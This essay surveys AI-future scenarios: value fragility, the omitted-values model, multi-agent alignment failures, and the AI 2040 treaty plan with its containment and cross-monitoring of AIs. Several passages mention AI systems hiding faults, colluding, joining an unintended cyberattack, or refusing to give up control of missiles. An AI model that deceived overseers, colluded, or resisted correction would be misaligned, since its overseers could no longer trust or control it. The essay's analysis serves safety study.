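An aligned superintelligence might also change under pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that an aligned AI may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones, and that AIs which don't put gaining power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. In the scenario, Elara-3 stays aligned because its honesty lets its developers see when its goals begin to drift and correct them. That may be enough for a contest that lasts a few months, but over many years a government that kept falling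 behind would be tempted to train the honesty out.

Kokotajlo finds the scenario "a bit too optimistic". Its main author, who is more hopeful about alignment than his colleagues, thinks the treaty could easily have collapsed into world war. He chose the version where it holds partly because it was easier to work out. The peace is therefore an assumption of the story, not a guaranteed result of the bargaining.

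### An AI with almost the right goals

Elara-3 was aligned, but the other superintelligences around it were not. A superintelligence without rivals could also be only partly aligned, if its builders gave it nearly all the values people hold but left something out.

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI with 95% of human values could produce a world much less than 95% as good. He imagines a mind that shares almost all human values but doesn't mind boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that humans most enjoy but doesn't care whether they match reality, so it feels that it has found the perfect lover or made an important discovery when it has done neither. A third values everything humans value except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

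In each case one value is missing, and almost everything good is lost as a result. Yudkowsky writes, "A single blow and all value shatters," but adds that not every missing value would have this effect.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not get bored by default, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. A traveller who will spend a year in a town does well to try a dozen restaurants and then keep going back to the best. People want variety even after they have found the best because of a quirk of human evolution, and an AI would want it only if someone built that desire in.

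Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines fragility more generally, as small differences between two sets of values leading to very different worlds when someone pursues each to the extreme. The extreme matters, because a person who never gets bored does no harm to the universe when other people control the rest of it. Yudkowsky's examples depend on a mind with control over nearly everything, which Alexander wanted his Gardener to have.

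### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

Yudkowsky relies on examples and refers readers to hundreds of his earlier posts for the argument. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a related claim in a mathematical model. In the model, people care about several things and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. These people give an AI a goal that includes only some of those things.

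Suppose an island has 64 megawatts of electricity, which it can use to make medicine or to heat homes. The islanders' welfare rises by one point each time the power for either use doubles and falls by one point each time it halves. In symbols, welfare is log₂(*m*) + log₂(*h*), where *m* and *h* are the megawatts used for medicine and heating. The islanders begin with too little medicine, so they tell an AI to make as much as it can, without mentioning heating.

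| Power for medicine (MW) | Power for heating (MW) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 8.8 |
| 32 | 32 | 10.0 |
| 56 | 8 | 8.8 |
| 63 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 63.999 | 0.001 | −4.0 |

At first the AI does what the islanders hoped. Welfare rises until half the power goes to medicine, and then it falls. In the last row, the whole island has enough heating power for one small electric heater. The AI keeps going because any power left for heating could make a little more medicine. It can never double the power for medicine again, since there are only 64 megawatts, but it can keep halving the power for heating indefinitely. Each halving subtracts another point.

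Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI's changes settle down, everything its goal doesn't mention ends up at the lowest possible level. If any of these things were higher, the AI could take a little more of it and spend it on its goal. They also prove that this must be disastrous, with welfare eventually falling below any given level, exactly when two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must produce a world that is either impossible or bad, and at least one of the omitted things must be able to fall far enough. Both conditions hold on the island. The result doesn't depend on how the AI searches for improvements, so a better search method doesn't help.

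They apply the model to a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's interactions, variety, and the well-being of the community, but the goal they set covers only the first two, which are easier to measure. In the calculation, total value rises and then falls below where it started, and the same happens with any other pair of the four. The numbers are made up, although the example resembles what many people dislike about social media.

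Leaving a value out is much worse than giving it the wrong weight. If the islanders' AI cared about heating but counted medicine three times as heavily, it would use 48 megawatts for medicine and 16 for heating. Welfare would be 9.6, close to the best possible 10. *On the fragility of values* makes a similar point about an AI that wants everything people want plus something of its own, such as gold statues. If the statues can never be worth more than one unit to the AI, while a good world is worth thousands, it will never give up more than one unit of human value to build them. On this view, human values are fairly robust once somebody has spelled them all out, and the risk lies in writing an incomplete list.

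That argument fails if the AI's desire for statues has no limit. But it answers the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's claim, that almost any mistake ruins everything, because a builder who includes every value but gets their weights wrong may still produce a very good world.

A commenter on the same post adds that an AI may produce things that aren't among its goals, just as the modern economy produces carbon dioxide. If the island's chemists can't work in freezing homes, an AI whose goal is to make medicine will heat those homes. This protects people only while the AI depends on their work. Once robots run the laboratories, heating the homes uses electricity without helping to make medicine.

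### Keeping the damage limited

The two conditions also show what would prevent disaster. If the islanders guarantee that heating never drops below 16 megawatts, the worst outcome the AI can cause is 9.6 points, which is still better than the 8.8 they started with. A law or a physical switch could provide such a floor, as long as the AI can't remove it. And if the AI could keep adding power stations forever, it could make more medicine without taking anyone's heating. Disaster would then be possible but not guaranteed. Abundance helps in this way, but land, sunlight and people's attention stay limited even in a very rich world.

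Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other protections. One is an AI that leaves everything outside its goal unchanged, so any progress towards the goal is a real improvement. But the AI has to know what to leave unchanged, and people gave it an incomplete goal because they couldn't list everything they care about.

The other is to let people change the goal as they go, or switch the AI off. The islanders could ask for more medicine, check the results every month, and stop at 32 megawatts. This is sure to help only if the AI doesn't waste what it takes, people include in the goal the things they currently care about most, and they can change the goal without the AI interfering. The AI must also change the world slowly enough for people to react. If it moves one megawatt a month, the islanders have two years to notice that it has done enough, but if it moves all the power in an afternoon,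 they will notice only after they have lost their heating.

A superintelligence is most likely to break the condition about speed. Slowing AI down, as Amodei has called for, would help even if researchers made no progress on alignment, because people would have more time to notice what they had left out. Handing over all decisions at once would remove that protection.

### Aligned one by one but not together

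Partial alignment can also happen when no single AI has a faulty goal. Suppose each of the thousand fish farmers on Alexander's polluted lake has an AI with perfect intent alignment, meaning that it does what its owner wants. Each AI disconnects its owner's filter to gain $299 a month, and together they leave every farm earning nothing.

Großmann argues that this is a general problem because alignment doesn't *compose*, which means that a group of aligned members isn't necessarily aligned. If a company shows that its AI is safe alone, someone still has to show that a million copies are safe together, and then check what happens when that group deals with people, governments and other groups. He expects the same problem at each level.

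For example, objecting to a building project used to take an evening, so few people did it. With AI, everyone in town can send a well-argued objection in a minute. Each AI has helped a citizen exercise a legal right, but a planning office with three clerks can't process ten thousand letters, so nobody gets permission to build anything.

The experiments Großmann cites are suggestive but don't establish his claim. Shen and colleagues built teams of agents from models trained to follow the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. The teams met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions were less ethical. This result is the most relevant because companies want AI to do this kind of work. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a common goal and a private way to communicate. Some began to pursue conflicting goals, and the group did worse, though agents that discussed colluding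 didn't always do it.

De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it kept its initial opinion, and found that conformity could push a whole population to the opposite opinion. But people also change their minds in groups, and sometimes they are right to. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents took part could change the group's decision, even with identical models and instructions, which makes the group hard to predict but not necessarily harmful.

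As Großmann acknowledges, these studies use "aligned" in different senses, and none shows that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. A defender of alignment could say that each agent had small faults and the group made them bigger. This hardly matters in practice, since no company can supply perfectly aligned agents.

The agents' goals do matter. If the thousand AIs on the lake all cared about the farmers' total income, none would disconnect, because each would see that saving $300 costs the lake $1,000. AIs with the same values and good communication would still have to coordinate, but they would have no reason to fight. Groups of intent-aligned AIs, however, inherit their owners' conflicts. Großmann's argument is therefore much stronger against Altman's plan, in which billions of people each have an AI that does what they ask, than against a single guardian or a group of AIs that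 share one goal. We also can't learn from his argument how often groups will go wrong, only that testing the members separately won't settle the question.

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had taken part in a cyberattack that they recognised was outside what OpenAI intended.

### Rare failures at scale

Even an AI that almost never fails can fail often if enough people use it. If an AI does something seriously wrong once in every million tasks, and people give it a billion tasks a day, it will fail this way about a thousand times a day. A hospital or a bank could cope with its share of these failures, but some failures are much worse than others.

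If each of *n* independent tasks has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a billion tasks a day and a *p* of one in a trillion, that chance is about 31% over a year. To keep it below 1% over ten years, *p* has to be below about one in 360 trillion.

Ordinary testing can't confirm a number like that. If researchers run a million tests and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which would still allow three thousand failures a day. They would have to rely instead on understanding how the AI works, or on protections that stop a failure from spreading.

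The formula assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one model share the same faults and may fail together. The average number of failures stays the same, but a thousand power stations failing at once do far more damage than a thousand failing on different days. Großmann adds that an AI that can copy itself could spread a single fault further, and that competition may favour AIs whose faults make them more successful.

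If a second AI checks the first and independently misses only one dangerous action in a thousand, it makes catastrophes a thousand times rarer. A copy of the same model would probably miss the same things, so the checker should be as different as possible from the AI it checks. This is a good reason to have several AI companies, despite the race between them.

### Which goods survive

| Good outcome | An aligned AI bargains with misaligned ones | One AI has almost the right goals | Each AI is aligned but the group isn't |
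|---|---|---|---|
| Cures and cheap goods | Survive after a delay | Survive if its goal includes them | Mostly survive |
| Peace | Survives while the deal holds | Survives, because nobody can fight it | At risk, because AIs serve rival states |
| A fair distribution | Only for those the aligned AI represents, and much of space is lost | Survives if its goal includes fairness | At risk from competition |
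| Protection from misuse | Poor until the deal, because misaligned AIs arm criminals | Survives if it values people's safety | Poor, because each AI helps its own user |
| Self-government | Partly survives on Earth | Disappears if its goal leaves out freedom | Survives but may weaken |
| The chance to correct mistakes | Lost for everything in the deal | Lost if the AI acts too fast or resists | Mostly survives |

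People have the best chance of recovering when the AIs are aligned but do badly as a group. Once the farmers on the lake see what has happened, they can agree on fines for pollution, and their AIs will help them write and follow the rules. The town with the overloaded planning office can limit each household to one objection. Agreeing on new rules may take years, though, and an accident that killed most people would prevent it.

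If an AI's goal leaves something out, the chance of recovery depends on whether anyone notices while they can still change the goal. The islanders could have saved themselves by adding one sentence about heating while they still had the power to do so.

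## Treaty first, superintelligence in 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 to give the world more time. Kokotajlo and his five co-authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but isn't one of the six, explains its ground rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. He hopes people will treat the plan as a minimum standard, so that anyone who proposes a different AI policy has to say where it leads and why that is better.

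In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the group gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is therefore about 4–17%. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

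### Counting the chips

Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. Under the deal, the US and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and use sales records to find the existing ones. They then move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect what the other is doing. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

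Under the deal, the two countries each regulate their own companies, without a world regulator, but they set the same limit on how capable an AI may be and raise it at the same time. Other countries join later. They get access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, but little voting power.

AI companies also have to publish their research, though not their trained models. A company has less reason to race for a discovery if its rivals can copy it, and companies that are behind can catch up. By the mid-2030s, several companies in several countries have equally good AI. Kokotajlo compares their models to competing foods with honest ingredient labels. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so no committee controls the only one, as a committee does in *AI 2027*.

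Finally, the two countries agree to destroy the data centres built under the deal if it breaks down. Otherwise, if they fell out after years of building, they would resume the race with perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing power as before. To make the agreement credible, each side leaves its data centres open to attack by the other. One idea is to put American ones in Mongolia, where China could easily bomb them.

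### A slowdown in which the economy nearly doubles every year

The two governments let AI improve quickly in the early 2030s, then halt its progress in the middle of the decade, when it matches the best human experts. By 2032–33, the economy is growing by about 85% a year. According to a footnote in the scenario, world output grows roughly 200-fold over the 2030s, which works out to an average of 70% a year.

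Countries agree to limit their growth to one doubling a year, because a small difference in growth rates soon becomes a large difference in power. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they start at the same size, the American economy is about nine times the size of the Chinese one after ten years. AI-run industry also has to stay inside special economic zones that all the parties can inspect, partly to stop anyone from using medical technology to make weapons.

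By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone else lives on a citizens' dividend, which the plan ties to the amount of computing power. Alexander says the dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for falling prices. These numbers are hard to take literally, because the dividend grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy that at most doubles each year can grow only fourfold. Either the government pays out a share of national output 16 times larger than before, or much of the increase comes from the way the scenario adjusts for prices.

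A legislature also has to vote for the dividend. Alexander expects AI forecasters to supply the political will. Once they have a good track record, they can convince voters and politicians that a policy will work and that the alternative is mass poverty. Good forecasts would help people who want the same outcome but disagree about how to get it, though they would do less to persuade company owners who know how much the dividend will cost them.

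### Using expert AIs to solve alignment

Kokotajlo thinks a few months' delay would not be enough to align a superintelligence. A misaligned AI may hide its faults, as Agent-4 did, so researchers can't just fix them as they appear. AI methods may also change several times on the way to superintelligence, and researchers may have to stop and start again each time. He doubts that human researchers alone could finish in ten years, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, could finish in a few years.

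Plan A needs honest AI researchers before anyone has solved alignment, so it relies at first on containment. The AIs run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from rival companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to people. Guards search visitors for memory sticks. Researchers also deliberately build some misaligned AIs, under strict controls, to see what they try.

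This would not contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes at the level of human experts. One reader doubted that people would still have a choice about handing over power after ten years alongside millions of human-level AIs. An author replied in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread that if containment doesn't work at that level, the pause has to come at a lower one. If alignment takes longer than expected, the pause continues, which is an advantage over *AI 2027*, where a rival two months behind sets the deadline.

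### What people settle before the handoff

Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments hand them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer, which includes control of the nuclear missiles and the final say over a few other dangerous powers. Presidents and parliaments still make everyday policy, but the AIs refuse if a president tries to launch the missiles for no good reason or to stage a coup.

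| Problem | Do people settle it before superintelligence? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Incomes, yes, but not who owns space | A citizens' dividend, and access to AI for every country that joins |
| Geopolitics | Partly | Inspections, limits on growth, and the threat to destroy data centres |
| Misuse | Mostly | Monitored data centres and industrial zones, and a ban on new advanced models that people can download |
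| Governance | Only until the handoff | National regulators and published research, then AIs with a veto |

The plan explains how each side would catch the other cheating but not how they would settle an honest disagreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American ones don't. The President calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, exists so that the stronger country doesn't automatically win. An author replied that the group had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better proposal, and still thought inspections plus improvised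 bargaining were a big improvement on the present. They probably are, but two governments that could wreck each other's economies would want to know the procedure before they signed.

The protection against misuse also threatens privacy. If nearly all business, research and politics runs through AI, whoever monitors the data centres can monitor almost everything. The same review says the plan guarantees that companies won't store users' conversations, but only for a tiny part of the world's computing power, equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It allows up to 100 billion chips' worth, a million times as much, with no such guarantee. The author replied that a race would bring even worse surveillance, and that Plan A would still work with far more private computing and without the ban on downloadable models. Since the plan could work with more privacy, governments could write stronger protection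 into the deal from the start, though the plan has no penalty if they remove it later.

A commenter on the review argued more generally that for every plan that spreads power widely, there is a nearly identical one in which the people who carry it out keep the power, and that they would prefer that one. Plan A makes keeping power this way harder because it involves rival governments and many companies with different interests. But the US and Chinese governments could still agree to spy on everyone else.

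### What the epilogue leaves to superintelligence

In the epilogue, people and superintelligences decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Delegates with AI advisers negotiate a treaty that bans slavery and torture in space. Everyone alive gets a tradable share, roughly one ten-billionth, of the resources humanity could ever reach.

The delegates need the AIs to work out exactly what counts as torture. A reader asked why, if the AIs can do that, they shouldn't answer the rest of moral philosophy before the delegates negotiate. One author largely agreed, writing in the AI Futures Project's thread that the AIs might be able to solve nearly all the problems and that "using the AIs to solve them is basically the right move". The epilogue describes a treaty and property shares because the group wanted to show concretely what the solutions might look like. In practice, the author thinks,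 people should mostly be handing off to the AIs by then.

Plan A therefore differs from the delegation premise in just one step, the claim that alignment is the only problem that matters before anyone builds a superintelligence. Under the plan, people must first also end the arms race, replace lost wages, prevent misuse and ensure that no single party will hold the superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence then solves the remaining problems.

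Before 2040, the plan also relies on expert-level AIs to do most of the alignment research, watch one another for signs of escape, and make the forecasts that voters use. People can still switch these AIs off, retrain them, or check their work against a rival company's model. After the handoff, people can't count on having those options, because an AI that can stop a president from launching missiles can also refuse to give up control of them.

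Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, and the handoff would be a good place to try this. Governments could give the AIs control of the missiles for ten years, then vote on whether to renew it. An expiry date protects people only if the AIs respect it, but an AI that ignored it would at least show that it wasn't aligned. Forethought would also delay decisions about space, which Plan A makes soon after superintelligence arrives.

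Postponing the hardest questions still helps, because by 2040 in the scenario people have secure incomes, several suppliers of AI and no arms race, so nobody has to accept a bad answer in a hurry. They have also spent years arguing with expert AIs about which values later systems should have. But Alexander expects that each country will end up giving its AIs its own values, or leaving the choice to companies and individuals, and that the AIs will then bargain over their differences. If they bargain by something like Nash's rule, a country with more data centres or robots in 2040 could turn that advantage into a permanently larger share of the future.

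The shares in space raise a similar problem, because a believer could tell an AI to keep her faithful to her religion for ever, and her neighbours might do the same to prove that they are just as devout. The AI would be perfectly aligned with each of them, but none of them could change their minds again. One participant in the thread proposed a rule that nobody may make a permanent commitment without understanding what they are giving up. Another wanted to go back to something like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Either proposal would require someone to overrule what the believer asks for today.

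The reply also depends on the AIs being good at philosophy. The author who favoured handing off admitted that this may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully. Nobody can test a theory of what makes a life worth living the way engineers can test a bridge by driving lorries across it, so an AI might produce persuasive but mistaken answers without people or the AI itself noticing.

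### If the treaty collapses

Arms control treaties don't last forever. Alexander notes that START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades before the two countries let them lapse in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He treats this as a reason to finish within a decade or two, since a treaty is more likely to survive until 2040 than for a century.

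Until then, the main deterrent is the threat to destroy data centres. *Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this with nuclear deterrence and finds it weaker. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the only sign of a dangerous advance in AI might be a disagreement between experts. A country whose economy depended less on AI could also gain from starting the destruction for reasons unrelated to safety.

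The deterrent also becomes more dangerous as the plan succeeds. In 2030, destroying the new data centres would mainly hurt technology companies. By 2036, the data centres produce the dividend that supports most American households. A president who ordered their destruction would cut off most voters' income, so the other side might reasonably doubt the order would come. The plan becomes harder to reverse every year as households come to depend more on the dividend.

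China might never sign the treaty. The AI Futures Project expects it to accept because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The reviewer puts the American lead at about eight months, doubts that it will grow, and points out that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. Kokotajlo and his colleagues accept that their argument would be weaker if China caught up, but say that the US would then have more reason to want a deal. One side will usually be behind and have a reason to want a treaty, but the leading side must also agree to it.

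Another reader objected that a richer China might not suit the Communist Party's leaders, who could lose much of their power over citizens. The reply was that these leaders would be in greater danger if they lost the race. This assumes that they see the danger in time, and the person who replied concedes that the leaders now treat AI as merely an important economic and military technology.

### Hidden chips and published research

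Alexander says inspectors would find about 98.5% of the existing chips. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of that is used for AI research, so the secret project has about 1/200 of the computing power openly used for the same work. The authors estimate that it would need more than ten years to build a superintelligence.

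A reader asked why a secret project would take so long when open projects were only about a year away. Progress depends heavily on computing power, which the secret project lacks. But its researchers can read everyone else's published work, so the deal aims to improve AI mainly by adding chips rather than finding better methods.

The estimate depends on that assumption. If someone published a method that could produce a superintelligence on modest hardware, counting chips would stop working. One critic in the AI Futures Project's thread wants criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research, as there are for nuclear secrets. Others replied that the two governments would then hold the method in secret, that each could use it without the other knowing, and that the public would find it harder to judge the risks. Publication makes cheating by companies easier to spot, while secrecy slows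 down everyone outside the government laboratories.

The authors expect that by 2040 reliable lie detectors will settle whether anyone has a secret project, since officials could use them to prove that they aren't hiding one. Kokotajlo puts the chance that expert-level AI could produce such detectors at about two in three. If it can't, inspectors would rely on spies and satellites, which the authors think would probably still find a project of that size.

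### A longer and deeper halt

Some critics want to stop AI for much longer. Axios reports that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready. The scenario includes an alternative, *Plan S*, in which governments shut down AI research for an unspecified time. A commenter proposed going further and destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them, and dispersing the teams that know how they work. If the agreement then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give them time to negotiate another one.

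The AI Futures Project replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but its main worry was secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips hardly matters when everybody else has billions, but it could matter a great deal in a world that has given up AI. The commenter answered that chips wear out after about five years, and that a secret superintelligence would have much less to work with if there were no robot factories or giant data centres for it to seize. This is a strong answer because Plan A builds the things a hostile AI would gain most from seizing.

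The commenter also thinks governments are better at controlling objects than ideas, and illustrates this with a story. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use, and academics suspect that the method also makes it smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because an offshore data centre was harming fish. By the time the regulator has talked to India, rivals have copied the method. Months later, the President hears about a worrying safety test while also dealing with a war and preparing to give a speech about the fish. AI assistants might speed up some of this work, but officials would still have other priorities.

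A long halt would postpone AI's benefits, and how much that matters depends on how people value the future. If a benefit loses 3% of its value for each year of waiting, it loses about a quarter of its value over ten years and about 95% over a hundred. Someone who is 60 today would almost certainly not live to see the end of a long halt. Plan A also delivers many benefits during the delay. Alexander expects the expert-level AIs to produce cures for cancer by 2035, so most patients would lose less from waiting for superintelligence than the date 2040 suggests.

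Supporters of a long halt disagree about what the extra time is for. The commenter expects politics to improve by itself and points out that France and Germany, bitter enemies a century ago, are now close friends. But they fought another world war before that happened. Another participant wants to use the time to make people more intelligent, so that wiser generations can decide about AI. Kokotajlo replied that raising intelligence across the whole population would take at least 40 years, and that cleverer people might race harder; many of the people now building AI are very intelligent.

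### Pausing or studying the later problems

People who worry about what happens after alignment can study individual problems, such as how to divide wealth, govern space or prevent coups, or they can try to delay superintelligence. Forethought recommends both, and lists a slower intelligence explosion as one way to avoid forcing civilisation onto one path.

The case for putting delay first is that it helps with every problem at once, including problems nobody has thought of yet. Research on dividing wealth, for example, does nothing to prevent a coup, and even a good proposal is useless if the race ends before any parliament can debate it. The case against is that a pause needs the consent of the world's most powerful governments, whereas researchers can start work on individual problems immediately.

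Suppose there are five such problems, and in a race each has a 30% chance of going disastrously wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all five go well is about 17%, and a pause that cuts each risk to 20% raises it to 33%. Research that halves the risk from just one problem raises it to 20%. On these invented numbers, campaigning for a pause does more good than the research only if it makes a pause at least 23 percentage points more likely, which would be hard for any campaign to achieve.

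Halving a risk through research is also hard, particularly when politicians would have to adopt the results in the middle of a race. If the research only cuts the risk from 30% to 28%, a campaign that makes a pause 3 percentage points more likely does just as much good. The argument for pausing is therefore strongest when research is unlikely to affect decisions in time. It is weaker when the pause itself depends on the research. For example, Plan A still has no procedure for settling disputes between the US and China, and governments would need one before the pause could start.

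### The dialogue of September 2026

The US and China have taken a much smaller step. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The hotline for AI incidents came out of the same talks, and the next exchange was due by November. The US government said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

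A hotline lets one government warn the other after something has gone wrong, whereas Plan A would require both to act beforehand by counting each other's chips, stationing inspectors in each other's data centres and stopping AI development at the same level of capability. A dialogue could lead to such measures, but it doesn't commit anyone to them. Trump still refuses to slow down. Within days of the summit, he and six companies signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

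The dialogue matters a little more if the deal works as Kokotajlo pictures it. He told Rodriguez and Cox that Plan A would be less like a signed treaty than like the wartime alliance between the US and the Soviet Union, when officials planned together constantly even though they distrusted and spied on each other. Hundreds of people in each government would have to be in regular contact, and a standing dialogue is one way to start. But the wartime allies already agreed on their enemy, while Washington and Beijing have yet to agree that racing to superintelligence endangers them both.

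He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Much of China's progress builds on American work, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. The US could begin without China's permission by tracking chips and limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research, perhaps to 20%, with the rest serving customers.

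## Which good outcomes survive when the assumption is weakened

The table lists what solves each of the four problems in the seven cases, from Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to the 2026 treaty plan. "The holder" is whoever the AI answers to. "Institutions" are governments, laws, treaties and other human arrangements. "Unexplained" means the writer skips the problem or describes a good result without saying how people reach it.

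| Case | Distribution | Geopolitics | Misuse | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guardian that follows humanity's extrapolated wishes | The AI | The AI after launch, unexplained before | The AI | The AI |
| The Future of Life Institute contest worlds | Institutions, the AI or unexplained, depending on the world | Institutions, with the AI taking over in one world | Institutions, with the AI taking over in two worlds | Institutions, the AI or unexplained, depending on the world |
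| Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* | Institutions for medicine, unexplained for lost wages | The holder, a coalition of democracies | Unexplained | Institutions, with help from AI |
| Altman's cheap access and shared ownership | Institutions | Unexplained | The holder, with institutions setting limits | Institutions |
| The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | The holder | The AI | The holder | The holder |
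| Competing superintelligences | The holder on Earth, a bargain between AIs in space | A bargain between AIs | Nothing before the bargain, then the AI | The holder |
| The treaty plan in *AI 2040* | Institutions | Institutions | Institutions | Institutions, with an AI veto from 2040 |

Another reader might mark a few cells differently, but only the guardian scenario leaves all four problems to the AI. Even that scenario doesn't explain how people avoid a war over the launch. The other writers mostly give people a larger role when they tell the story year by year, because they have to say what happened before the AI was ready.

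In the two stories where the holder decides who gets what, the holder also decides who governs, so people can't vote for someone who would change the shares if they're unfair. Most of the writers who explain how to prevent misuse would restrict who can use powerful AI, which also gives more power to whoever sets the restrictions.

The later scenarios also leave less to the AI. In the 2004 scenario it does everything, while in the 2026 treaty plan it gets a veto after people have settled most other questions. Writers may have learned from objections to the earlier scenarios. But the AI Futures Project published three of the seven, including the last two, so the change could also come from one group changing its mind.

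### Problems that arrive too early

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse object to the delegation premise mainly because of timing. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in about a decade, while people still think, argue and hold meetings at their usual speed. If the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to choose a much riskier course.

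Superintelligent advisers would help with such decisions, but some will have to be made before those advisers exist. A general or a company's chief executive might use AI well short of superintelligence to take permanent control of a country. A superintelligence that arrived later would answer to the people who seized power, so nobody else could ask it to restore the old balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because an AI can take over more easily with willing human helpers who already have some power.

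The same may happen to public debate. AI that can mislead millions of people could arrive before AI that can help regulate it, and voters would then have to choose the regulations while being misled.

People can sometimes postpone a problem until they have better help. For example, governments could agree to temporarily ban sending probes to settle other star systems, then use superintelligence to work out how to divide space before anyone claims it. But they would have to agree on the ban before the first probe leaves.

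### Opportunities that close

Some problems that will arise late are easier to solve early. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. If the next one lasts as long, diplomats with no experience of a space economy will have written its rules.

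Institutions can also be slow for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on a Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. A superintelligence could have read the results in a second but would still have had to wait for the meeting.

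Elections and appointments take longer still. Presidents and chief executives usually keep their jobs for years, so those in office when an intelligence explosion begins will probably make many of the most important decisions during it. Voters and boards who want someone more responsible have to choose that person before it begins.

A superintelligence would probably design better institutions quickly, but existing institutions would have to adopt them, and the officials who would lose power would have strong reasons to delay.

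### Sharing power before anyone has won

Agreements to share power are the clearest example of a time-limited opportunity. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the US and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. They say both could accept because a country would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of having everything.

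That is true if the country's *utility*, the value it places on an outcome, is *concave*, meaning that each extra unit of resources adds less value than the one before. A simple concave function is the square root, so that a share *s* of the world's resources is worth √*s*, having all of them is worth 1, and having none is worth 0. Suppose the trailing country has a 20% chance of winning the race and the leader an 80% chance.

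| | Value of racing for everything | Value of a guaranteed share equal to its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing country | 0.2 × √1 = 0.20 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |
| Leading country | 0.8 × √1 = 0.80 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |

Both countries prefer the deal. The trailing country would accept any guaranteed share above 4%, because √0.04 is 0.2. The leader would accept anything above 64%, because √0.64 is 0.8. Any split that gives the trailing country between 4% and 36% therefore suits both.

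Suppose the leader has won. It can keep everything, which is worth 1, or keep its promise, which is worth 0.89. If the trailing country has won instead, keeping its promise leaves it with only 0.45. Either winner would do better by breaking the deal, and the loser has nothing left to offer. The deal worked like insurance against losing, which a country no longer needs once it has won.

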